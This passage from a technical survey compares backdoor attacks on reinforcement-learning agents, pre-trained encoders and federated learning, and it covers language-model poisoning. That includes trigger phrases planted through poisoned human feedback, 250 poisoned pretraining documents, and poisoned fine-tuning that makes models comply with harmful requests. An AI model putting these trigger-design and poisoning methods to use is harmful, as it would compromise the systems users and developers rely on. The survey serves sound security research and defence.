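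To find such steps, the attacker trains its own network to estimate how good each action was. The attacker also adds the trigger to some steps that went badly, leaves the action unchanged and sets the reward to the lowest value seen so far. The agent then learns to associate ignoring the trigger with poor results.

Four environments appear in both papers, so the results give a rough idea of how much the older attacks depended on unlimited rewards:

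| Environment | TrojDRL, unbounded | SleeperNets, unbounded | TrojDRL, bounded | SleeperNets, bounded | Q-Incept, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 98.4% | 100% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 86.7% | 100% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 57.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

The figures are average ASRs. The comparison isn't exact, because the two papers used different poisoning rates and TrojDRL could force actions only in the second paper. But the drop for SleeperNets in Highway Merge is too large for these differences to explain, especially as the attacker in the bounded test poisoned 10% of the time steps.

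Q-Incept also reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in Frogger and Pacman with 0.3% of steps poisoned. In CAGE-2, a simulation of network defence, it reached 93.2% with 1% of steps poisoned, but stayed below 5% without the false actions. Some results varied greatly between training runs. For example, the 61.6% in Highway Merge has a standard deviation of 23 points.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to attack because the target action is to do nothing, which a player can often do for several steps without harm. In Frogger, one move down at the wrong moment can end the game, so training strongly discourages the agent from learning it. Highway Merge has only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. An attack that has succeeded only in Breakout may therefore fail in tasks where single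 actions matter more.

### Choosing the states and the behaviour

TrojDRL poisons states at regular intervals, and SleeperNets picks them at random. BadRL, which Cui, Han and colleagues presented in 2023, concentrates on decisive states. According to the SleeperNets paper, a BadRL attacker first trains a network to estimate where the target action would do the most harm, then poisons those states. The attacker needs full access to the victim's environment in advance, which is unlikely if the environment is proprietary.

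In the SleeperNets tests, BadRL had a lower ASR than TrojDRL in all six environments, and only 0.2% in Highway Merge. Those tests used a hand-made trigger instead of BadRL's optimised one, so they understate how well the full attack works. BadRL's ASR may also have been low because the states in which an action does the most harm are also those in which the agent has most reason to avoid it.

When poisoning starts also matters. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent learning to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When they poisoned its training from the beginning, the ASR rose quickly, but the clean return stayed near zero. Their method instead waits until the agent's performance has levelled off. It then selects the sensor reading that most influences the agent's choices and searches for the most effective value to put there. The ASR in Hopper reached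 98.3%, and when the trigger was absent, the agent performed nearly as well as a clean one.

Some backdoors don't reduce the return, so measuring the return alone won't reveal them. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that must earn rewards while keeping a separate measure of danger, called the cost, below a limit. When the trigger appears, the agent pursues its reward and ignores the limit. For example, a car might still reach its destination but drive through a hazard on the way.

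### Opponents and teammates as triggers

A patch on the screen is useful only to an attacker who can alter what the agent sees. In a competitive game, the attacker may be able to play against the agent instead. *BACKDOORL* (2021) introduced the first backdoor for agents in competitive games, triggered by a sequence of the opponent's moves. *BAFFLE* (2022), a later paper on poisoned datasets, points out that these moves are all legal. To notice the trigger, a defender would have to recognise a pattern spread over several steps.

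The attacker needs much more control over training than in TrojDRL. According to the SleeperNets paper, the attacker runs the whole training process and uses imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy examples of behaviour. The agent learns to switch to a fixed losing policy after the opponent performs the trigger sequence.

Other researchers had already used behaviour as a trigger in traffic control, where a malicious car activates the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. A trigger can also be a series of observations, none of which would activate the backdoor alone. In a 2019 attack on networks with memory, the bad behaviour continued after the trigger had disappeared.

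When several agents work as a team, the attacker may need to compromise only one of them. *BLAST* (2025) trains a backdoor into a single agent and alters its rewards so that it disrupts its teammates when the trigger, a pattern of movement over time, appears. The other agents have no backdoor, but they have learned to rely on the compromised one.

### Poisoned datasets

All of these attacks interfere with training or with the environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and never tries an action itself, which is useful when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Developers often collect these datasets from third parties. An attacker who supplies part of the data can change the recorded states, actions and rewards without access to the training process, much as in BadNets.

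Many offline algorithms have some protection against unusual data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for instance, lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely occur in the dataset, because the agent has little evidence about their results. If the attacker pairs the trigger with a rare action, CQL may learn to avoid that action however large the recorded reward is.

BAFFLE poisons a random selection of steps. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, compared it with an attack that chooses the steps more carefully. They first train a network on the clean dataset and look for steps with a large temporal-difference error,

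$$\delta = \big|\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big|.$$

The attacker selects steps with a large gap between the value that the network predicted for an action and the value implied by the reward and the next state, because these steps have the most influence on what the agent learns. In each selected step, the attacker makes one sensor reading inconsistent with the others, replaces the action with a nearby but worse one, and records a high reward.

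They used BAFFLE with 10% of the steps poisoned and their own attack with 5%, and measured the damage as lost return. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot trained with CQL, the results were as follows:

| Return | BAFFLE | CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 3,402 | 3,430 |
| Trigger every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 |
| Trigger every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 |
| Trigger every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 |

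The new attack did far more damage when the trigger appeared every ten steps, but this extra damage almost disappeared when the trigger appeared every twenty. Both the choice of steps and the form of the trigger mattered. Under the most frequent trigger, the attack left a return of 452. The return was 2,972 when the steps were chosen at random and everything else was unchanged, and 2,741 with BAFFLE's kind of trigger, which sets a reading to its median value.

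On Hopper, a normal agent's return was about 2,000. BAFFLE reduced it to 951 even without the trigger, so the attack damaged the agent's normal performance as well as planting a backdoor. With CS-GBA, the return without the trigger was 1,941 when 5% of the steps were poisoned, but it fell to 937 when 10% were poisoned.

Zhao and colleagues compare the two attacks with each other, but not with a cleanly trained agent that receives the same false sensor readings. Kiourti and colleagues used such a control for TrojDRL. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the lost return comes from the backdoor and how much from the false readings themselves, which the walking robot receives every ten steps.

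### Tampered software and finished policies

An attacker can also tamper with the user's training software or with the trained policy. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) proposes one attack of each kind. Both exploit developers' habit of downloading code and trained policies from public repositories without inspecting them closely.

The first, TrojanentRL, hides the attack in the rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores the agent's recent experience. The altered buffer changes the stored data when it detects a white-pixel trigger in the stored screens. The learning process is close to that of TrojDRL's weak attacker, but the poisoning now happens inside a software library. If the user discards the agent and trains another with the same library, the new agent acquires the backdoor too. Vyas and colleagues therefore describe the attack as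 robust against every defence that retrains the agent, but this holds only if the defender retrains with the compromised library.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, changes the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data. The attacker selects one neuron in each layer. The first responds to the trigger, each later one responds to the neuron before it, and the last steers the output towards the target action. These neurons stay inactive on screens without the trigger. Changing the weights takes minutes, instead of the hours or days that training takes. The attacker can then upload the policy under a name similar to the original's. Vyas and colleagues report that both attacks rivalled earlier ones in six Atari games.

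### Printed triggers on a real robot

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, where the attacker can place exactly the same pixels in every image. A camera on a moving robot records a printed trigger from changing angles and in changing light. The robot may also have sensors that the trigger doesn't affect.

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested printed floor patches as triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The attacker wanted it to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight ahead when it saw the patch. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on the real robot.

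Their attack trains the policy on many versions of the trigger. An image generator produces varied patches, which the attacker further changes in size, brightness and contrast and sometimes partly covers. The attacker poisons the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative. For the test, the researchers printed one of the generated patches and put it on the robot's route. With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the results were:

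| Policy | Reached the goal without the trigger | ASR with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets did worst, despite its perfect record in simulation. The ranking was the same with a second training algorithm, where the new attack reached 76.3% and SleeperNets 11.9%.

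The ASR of the new attack fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, and to 51.6% when they chose the steps to poison at random. The second result again supports BadRL's idea of concentrating on decisive states. Poisoning 15% of the steps instead of 5% raised the ASR to 89.4%, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of clean runs.

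Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed triggers to the laser sensor, whose readings differ each time the robot meets the patch, but their tests don't rule out variation in the camera image as the cause. The paper describes an attacker who can only add triggers to a small part of the training data. However, the method also trains the policy directly towards the target movement, so the attacker must control part of the training program. This makes the comparison with TrojDRL and SleeperNets uneven, because those older attacks teach the behaviour less directly, through rewards.

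### Poisoned human feedback

Many language models also learn from rewards. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A malicious annotator can add a trigger phrase to some of the prompts and mark the harmful answer as the better one. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) uses this method to plant a phrase that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer to triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. But for the backdoor to carry over to the language model, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, which is a lot for one annotator among many. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan and colleagues,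 2024) tests direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and finds that 0.5% can be enough if the attacker chooses the most influential examples to poison.

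## How does a backdoor in a pre-trained model reach the user's own task?

The attacks on federated learning and on agents take place while a model learns the task it will be used for. An attacker who tampers with a pre-trained model usually has to finish before that task exists, without knowing the user's labels or data. The user then replaces the provider's output layer, which removes the label that a BadNets-style backdoor targets.

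At least part of the pre-trained encoder remains in the user's model, so the attacker has to make the trigger change the encoder's features in a way that will affect whatever classifier the user adds. Some methods require the attacker to guess one of the user's classes, while others need no knowledge of the task.

### From US to Swedish traffic signs

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary backdoor and hope that some of it carries over. Gu and colleagues tried this when they adapted their US traffic-sign network to Swedish signs. They retrained the layers after the convolutional ones from scratch, and did the same with an honest US network for comparison. Average accuracy on Swedish signs was as follows:

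| US network at the start | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and only 2.5 in the clean one, so part of the backdoor did carry over. But it was much weaker than on US signs, where a backdoor trained with random wrong labels had reduced accuracy on triggered images to 1.3%. The effect also varied by class. On Swedish warning signs, the trigger lowered accuracy by 17.3 points in the clean network and 22.6 in the backdoored one, so the sticker itself probably caused most of the damage there.

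Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that were active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to Swedish signs with the trigger. The user's clean photos would have left these neurons inactive, so training would have done little to adjust the new connections from them. When the trigger activates the neurons, their signals pass through connections whose weights are still more or less random. This may be why the trigger causes errors without leading to any particular label.

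The amplified versions multiply the input weights of those neurons. The average drop of 25% reported in the paper's abstract comes from the version amplified 20 times, which had 45.1% accuracy on triggered signs, compared with 70.2% for the network without a backdoor. The amplified version also scored 4.4 points lower than that network on clean signs, which a user with a good point of comparison might notice.

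### Latent backdoors

An attacker who can guess one of the user's future classes can plant a latent backdoor, which is inactive in the provider's model and starts to work when the user adds that class. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced this attack in *Regula Sub-rosa*. In their example, the attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake anyone with a certain tattoo for Elon Musk. The provider's network was trained on other celebrities and has no label for Musk, but a company that adapts it may add one.

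The attacker first adds Musk to the network temporarily and trains it on photos of him and of other people. Next, the attacker averages the features that his photos produce at some inner layer $k$. Call this average $\varphi$, and let $h^{(k)}_\theta(x)$ be the features of an image $x$ at that layer. The attacker searches for a trigger pattern that already moves images towards $\varphi$, then trains the network to minimise

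$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big\lVert h^{(k)}_\theta(G(x)) - \varphi \big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second gives any face with the trigger the features of Musk's face. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, so the released network has no label for Musk.

If a user freezes at least the first $k$ layers and trains the rest on clean, correctly labelled photos of employees, including Musk, that training completes the backdoor. The new layers learn to label features near $\varphi$ as "Musk". A photo of a stranger with the trigger also produces those features, so the network labels the stranger "Musk" too.

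Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with a small square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The attacker had 45 to 50 images of the target class, or three in the iris task:

| User's task | ASR, several target images | ASR, one target image | Clean accuracy (honest network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
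| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

The clean accuracies are for the attack with several images. Yao and colleagues call them comparable to those of a network without the backdoor, but the backdoor lowered accuracy on faces by 5.6 points. The search for a suitable trigger also mattered, since 100 randomly generated patterns all had an ASR below 20% on traffic signs.

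The target images don't have to closely resemble the user's data. With smartphone photos of real stop signs, the ASR on a US sign classifier was again 100%. In another test, the attacker used online photos of politicians, and the user trained on frames from videos of members of Congress. The ASR was 99.8% for one target politician. An attacker who isn't sure whom the user will include can plant several backdoors at once, though the ASR fell to 60% with nine targets.

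This attack works only if the attacker correctly guesses that the user's task will include the target class and that the user will leave the poisoned layers frozen. The attacker can influence the second choice, because providers often recommend which layers to freeze and many users follow the instructions. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell to 0% if the user retrained any layer before the one where the attacker had placed the backdoor.

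### A two-dimensional example

The attacker can also tie the trigger to a point in feature space unrelated to any class. Suppose an encoder turns each film review into two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, and gives all favourable reviews the features $(2, 0)$ and all hostile ones $(-2, 0)$. The attacker has trained the encoder to turn any review that contains the trigger into $v = (0, 5)$.

The user freezes the encoder and trains a classifier with the score

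$$s(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2,$$

where a positive score means "favourable" and a negative one "hostile". Every triggered review reaches the classifier as $(0, 5)$ and gets the score $5w_2$. The classifier has no way to distinguish one triggered review from another, so it gives them all the same label. This would also be true of a more complicated classifier, or of one that sorted the reviews by genre.

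The label of a triggered review depends on the sign of $w_2$. The user's training makes $w_1$ positive but leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because the gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $z_2$, which is 0 for every clean review. If that value was 0.1, triggered reviews score 0.5 and count as favourable, whereas if it was −0.1, they score −0.5 and count as hostile. The attacker released the encoder before the user drew this random number, so the attacker could not have known which label triggered reviews would get.

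A second trigger can solve this problem. If the attacker ties it to the opposite point, $(0, -5)$, its score is $-5w_2$, so it always produces the other label. The attacker then has a trigger for each label and only has to find out which is which. Alternatively, an attacker who knows that the user will classify reviews by opinion can tie the trigger to $(2, 0)$, the features of a favourable review. The score is then $2w_1$, which training has made positive whatever the value of $w_2$.

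In a real encoder, triggered inputs land near the chosen point instead of exactly on it. The attack still works if the point is far from the boundary between two labels, but if the point is close to the boundary, some triggered inputs can land on the other side, and the ASR falls.

### BadEncoder

BadEncoder uses the features of a known class, like the last trigger in the example. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attacked image encoders that learn from unlabelled pictures. The attacker chooses a downstream task and a target class, such as "truck", and finds a picture of a truck to serve as a reference image $r$. If $h$ is the original encoder, $h'$ the backdoored one and $\text{sim}$ the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, the attacker minimises

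$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{sim}(h'(G(x)),\,h'(r))\big] \;-\; \lambda_1\,\text{sim}(h'(r),\,h(r)) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{sim}(h'(x),\,h(x))\big].$$

The first term moves triggered images towards the truck. The second keeps the truck's features close to where they were, so the user's classifier still recognises it. The third does the same for clean images in general, which preserves the encoder's usefulness. All three were necessary. Removing the second term cut the ASR in the main test from 99.7% to 59.2%. Removing the third cut it to 9.1% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 50.1%.

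Jia and colleagues planted backdoors in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and then trained new classifiers on its features. The attack success rate was 98.6% on German traffic signs, 99.1% on house numbers and 99.7% on another set of everyday objects. With a clean encoder, the same triggers led to the target class in 2.8%, 37.5% and 10.4% of cases. The 37.5% for house numbers is high because the target was the most common digit in the dataset.

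The attack also worked on two encoders that large companies had released, one that Google trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. The ASR was at least 98.9% on every task. CLIP can also classify images without further training by comparing them with descriptions such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor carried over to these classifiers, with an ASR of at least 99.8%. Some of them were inaccurate even without the backdoor, such as the one for house numbers, which classified only 11.7% of clean images correctly.

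The attacker doesn't need the original training data. With 10,000 photos of food instead, the attack success rate (ASR) on the three tasks was between 84.8% and 98.2%. The choice of reference image matters far more. Of three truck photos from the internet, one gave an ASR of 99.7%, another 11.6% and the third 0.2%. The user's classifier did not recognise the second and third as trucks, so the trigger led to the wrong class. Using all three photos together gave an ASR of 99.2%.

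### NeuBA and BadPre

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, presented NeuBA, an attack that makes no assumptions about the user's classes. It adds a second pre-training objective, which pulls the encoder's output for any input containing a trigger towards that trigger's fixed vector. They used six triggers and placed the six vectors far apart, hoping that at least one would fall on each side of whatever boundary the user's classifier learned. For text, they chose rare symbols such as ≡ and ⊕ as triggers, because fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor if the user's data contained the triggers.

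Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on detecting positive reviews, toxic posts and spam. As in the two-dimensional example, the label a trigger produced changed when they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed, but there was usually a trigger for each label. Counting the best one, the average ASR was between 91.9% and 100%, and the encoders did about as well on clean text as encoders without a backdoor. They fine-tuned the whole network. However, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report that both NeuBA and latent backdoors often fail under full fine-tuning on a very different task, and they present a backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning.

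Every task in the NeuBA experiments had only two labels. An attacker with six triggers cannot cover all the labels of a task that has dozens, and the six triggers sometimes failed to cover even two. In an image network with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers, all six triggers led to the same label in two of the three tasks.

The attacker also has to find out which trigger produces the desired label. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a study of defences for text models, the attacker tries the planted triggers on the user's finished model until one works. This requires a way to send inputs to that model and see the results.

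*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) takes a less precise approach. Encoders such as BERT learn by filling in words that the trainer has hidden. In sentences with the trigger, the attacker replaces the correct answer with a random word, so the encoder learns to produce poor features whenever the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues report that the backdoor carried over to a wide range of language tasks.

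*UOR* (2023), a later paper on such attacks, argues that BadPre mainly disrupts the model and does not activate a specific label. *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, however, describes an attacker who searches BadPre's triggers for one that produces a chosen label, as with NeuBA. Both accounts can be right, because poor features may still push most triggered inputs to the same side of a classifier's boundary, even though the attacker has no fixed vectors to plan around for each label.

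### Poisoned weights in text models

Earlier attacks on text encoders required some knowledge of the task. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) considers an attacker who knows what kind of task the user has in mind but has neither the user's data nor the training settings. The attacker trains the backdoor on a substitute dataset. Later fine-tuning may undo the backdoor, so the attacker uses a method called RIPPLES to look for weights at which the backdoor and the ordinary task conflict less. The method uses the inner product of the gradients for the two goals. If it is negative, a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other. The ASR after the user's fine-tuning was as high as 100%.

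### Poisoned documents in pre-training

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker supplies or alters the pre-trained model. With large language models, an attacker can instead tamper with the training data, because providers train these models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. But larger models are trained on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes more than an attacker could realistically supply.

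*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

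Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. They didn't report an ASR for these models.

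With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

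The result also held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pre-training with poisoned text. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when they put many in the same training batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text, but they did not test this explanation directly.

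Providers normally train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, so we don't know how many a provider's filters would have removed, though long runs of random tokens might be easy to spot. The results also don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a larger model or a more complicated behaviour, such as making an agent take a harmful action in one particular situation.

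An attacker may instead be able to poison the fine-tuning data, for example by working for a contractor that supplies it. Souly and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, and the model continued to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

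## What does the attacker need in each setting, and how realistic is it?

Attacks in all three settings can reach an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. The attacker might be the owner of a phone, the developer of a simulator or the publisher of a language encoder. Each can change different things, and each depends on something outside their control.

| | Federated learning | Reinforcement learning | Transfer learning |
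|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker alter? | Data on some clients, and sometimes the updates they send | States, actions or rewards in training, the simulator, recorded data or the finished policy | The weights of a pre-trained model, or the data from which others train it |
| What does the attacker know? | The data on those clients, and the joint model if the attacker controls their software | Anything from states and actions alone to every stored reward | Everything about a model they publish, but little about the user's task |
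| What is out of their control? | The server, the honest clients and usually the choice of rounds | Usually the network and the learning algorithm | The user's data, labels and choice of layers to retrain |
| Can they act more than once? | Yes, whenever the server picks one of their clients | Yes, until training ends | Usually not after the user has downloaded the model |
| Must they place the trigger later? | Yes for an added patch, no for a feature that occurs naturally | Usually, on the screen, in the robot's surroundings or through an opponent's moves | Usually, in an input to the user's model |
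| Who could do it? | A phone's owner, someone with malware on phones, or a member organisation | A training provider, or a supplier of simulators, software or data | A model's publisher, someone who re-uploads it, an author of web pages or a data contractor |

The attacker's need to place the trigger is easy to overlook because researchers simply add it to the test images in experiments. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for federated backdoors, found that most attack code adds the trigger after rescaling the pixel values. An attacker who sticks a note on a sign can only change the image before that step. When they corrected a related error in the code for one attack, A3FL, the attack became much less effective.

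### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The edge-case attacks of Wang and colleagues needed 0.5–1% of clients. TrojDRL needed as little as 0.025% of time steps, and 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest language model's training text. These percentages count different things, so they don't show that language models are the easiest target. TrojDRL's share is about 150 times the documents' share, yet TrojDRL altered 20,000 states, while the documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The order therefore depends on whether we compare shares or counts, and neither measures how easy an attack is to carry out.

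The share of clients an attacker controls is an ambiguous measure of its budget, even within federated learning. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of clients, each of which poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. If all clients held equal amounts of data, about 3% of the training examples were poisoned. *SoK* therefore describes an attacker's budget by the number of malicious clients, the updates they submit, the weight of those updates in the average, the poisoned examples behind them and the number of trigger pixels in those examples.

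The effort needed to scale up an attack also differs. An attacker who wants ten times as many phones has to buy or break into them, but the developer of a malicious simulator can poison 3% of time steps as easily as 0.3%. The main reason to choose the lower figure is to avoid detection.

### How often a malicious client takes part

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attack lasting five rounds is almost impossible. They base this on the probability that a server draws the same client in five successive rounds, which is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ if it draws 10 of its 100 clients at random for each round.

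That is true for an attacker with one client, but an attacker with ten needs only one of them to be in each round. The chance of this is 1 minus the chance that all ten places go to the 90 honest clients:

$$1-\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 0.67, \qquad 0.67^5 \approx 0.13 .$$

An attack also doesn't have to run in successive rounds. Over 200 rounds, the server draws a single malicious client about 20 times, which was enough for an attack success rate of about 50% in *SoK*'s main experiment.

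Random selection is a much bigger obstacle to attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, only about 0.8% of rounds include four or more of them. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. Their calculation treats the draws as independent, but a server doesn't draw the same client twice in a round, so the correct number is 69, which is hardly more realistic.

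Some published attacks assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. According to *SoK*, the original image experiments with the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) included all the attackers in every round when the attack ran over many rounds, and a later variant always included four attackers among ten clients. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) calls such a fixed number unrealistic, because a server that cannot tell malicious clients from honest ones can only pick at random. When its experiments picked clients at random, DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos, even though the server had no defence.

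### Attacks under random selection

BackFed tested DBA and four other attacks under random selection. The attackers controlled 10% of clients for 300 rounds, and the server used FedAvg with equal weights. CIFAR-10 was divided among 100 clients, with 10 per round. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, had 3,550 writers as clients, with 30 per round. The average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack was as follows:

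| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The same patch for every attacker | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| One piece of a patch per attacker (DBA) | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs (edge cases) | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A patch optimised against the current model (A3FL) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| A pattern produced by a second network (IBA) | 100% | 97.6% |

Random selection doesn't prevent backdoors in general. Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's poor results to its attackers no longer taking part together, and DBA did improve when they restored conditions like those of the original paper. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *SoK* also drew clients at random, and splitting the trigger made almost no difference by the end of its attack on CIFAR-10. BackFed used a small network for FEMNIST, and *SoK*'s split attack needed longer local training on that kind of network, so the 0.2% may partly reflect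 a poorly tuned attack.

IBA's high scores also call for some caution. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers of this kind had an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, so they work partly as adversarial examples. IBA also requires malicious clients to share the current trigger with one another and to train their trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, which may take too long if the server has a deadline for updates.

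### Uneven data and unreliable devices

Chen and colleagues built a test system called TFLlib to compare attacks under more realistic conditions. They used 100 clients, drew 10 at random per round and made 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10% of clients malicious. The attackers could see one another's past updates but not those of honest clients. The server used FedAvg without any defence against poisoning.

In the "practical" condition, some clients had many more examples of certain classes than others, slow devices trained for fewer passes, and poor connections prevented some updates from arriving. In the "ideal" condition, the data was divided evenly and devices were reliable, although FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer.

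The study tested six attacks: DBA, edge-case backdoors, model replacement, A3FL, Neurotoxin and CerP, in which the malicious clients cooperate to make their updates look harmless. It used two datasets of each type:

- **Images:** CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.
- **Text:** IMDB film reviews and AGNews articles.
- **Tables:** Purchase100, which contains shopping records, and Texas100, which contains hospital records.

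A3FL and CerP were tested only on images.

Many papers report the ASR in the final round, which may be unusually good or bad. Chen and colleagues instead calculate two measures over the set $L$ of the last 10% of rounds:

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}\text{ASR}_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}(\text{ASR}_t-\text{BSA})^2}.$$

BSA is the sustained attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the measured rounds. BSV is called a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so it is the standard deviation of the ASR over those rounds. If the ASR is 90% in half of the rounds and 50% in the other half, BSA is 70% and BSV is 20 percentage points. Measuring only the final round would give either 90% or 50%.

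In the ideal condition, several attacks had a sustained ASR close to 100% on many datasets. In the practical condition, several still did well on CIFAR-10, IMDB and AGNews, but results on the tabular datasets were uneven. On Texas100, the edge-case attack worked at every share of malicious clients, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had a much lower ASR. On Purchase100, DBA did well at only one share of malicious clients, and at that share the model's clean accuracy collapsed, so its operator would probably have noticed. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Even attacks with a high average ASR could vary greatly from round to round, particularly on the image and tabular datasets.

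The comparison between the two conditions doesn't show how much random selection matters, although Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to it. As the paper defines them, the conditions differ in how the data is divided and how reliable the devices are, while random selection applies to every attack. Chen and colleagues describe this version of the paper as incomplete. It presents the results mainly as graphs and omits many settings, including how much each attack enlarged its updates, which makes the weak results for model replacement hard to interpret.

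### What federated platforms offer

The same study lists the features of 14 software platforms for federated learning. All of them offer FedAvg.

| Platform | Purpose | Secure aggregation | Defence against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFF (Google) | simulation | no | none |
| FLUTE (Microsoft) | simulation | no | none |
| FATE (WeBank) | real use | yes | none |
| IBM FL | real use | yes | Krum |
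| MindSpore (Huawei) | real use | yes | none |
| PySyft (OpenMined) | real use | no | none |
| FedLearner (ByteDance) | real use | no | none |
| FederatedScope (Alibaba) | both | no | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL (Baidu) | both | yes | none |
| FedScale (Michigan) | simulation | yes | none |
| FedML (USC) | both | yes | none |
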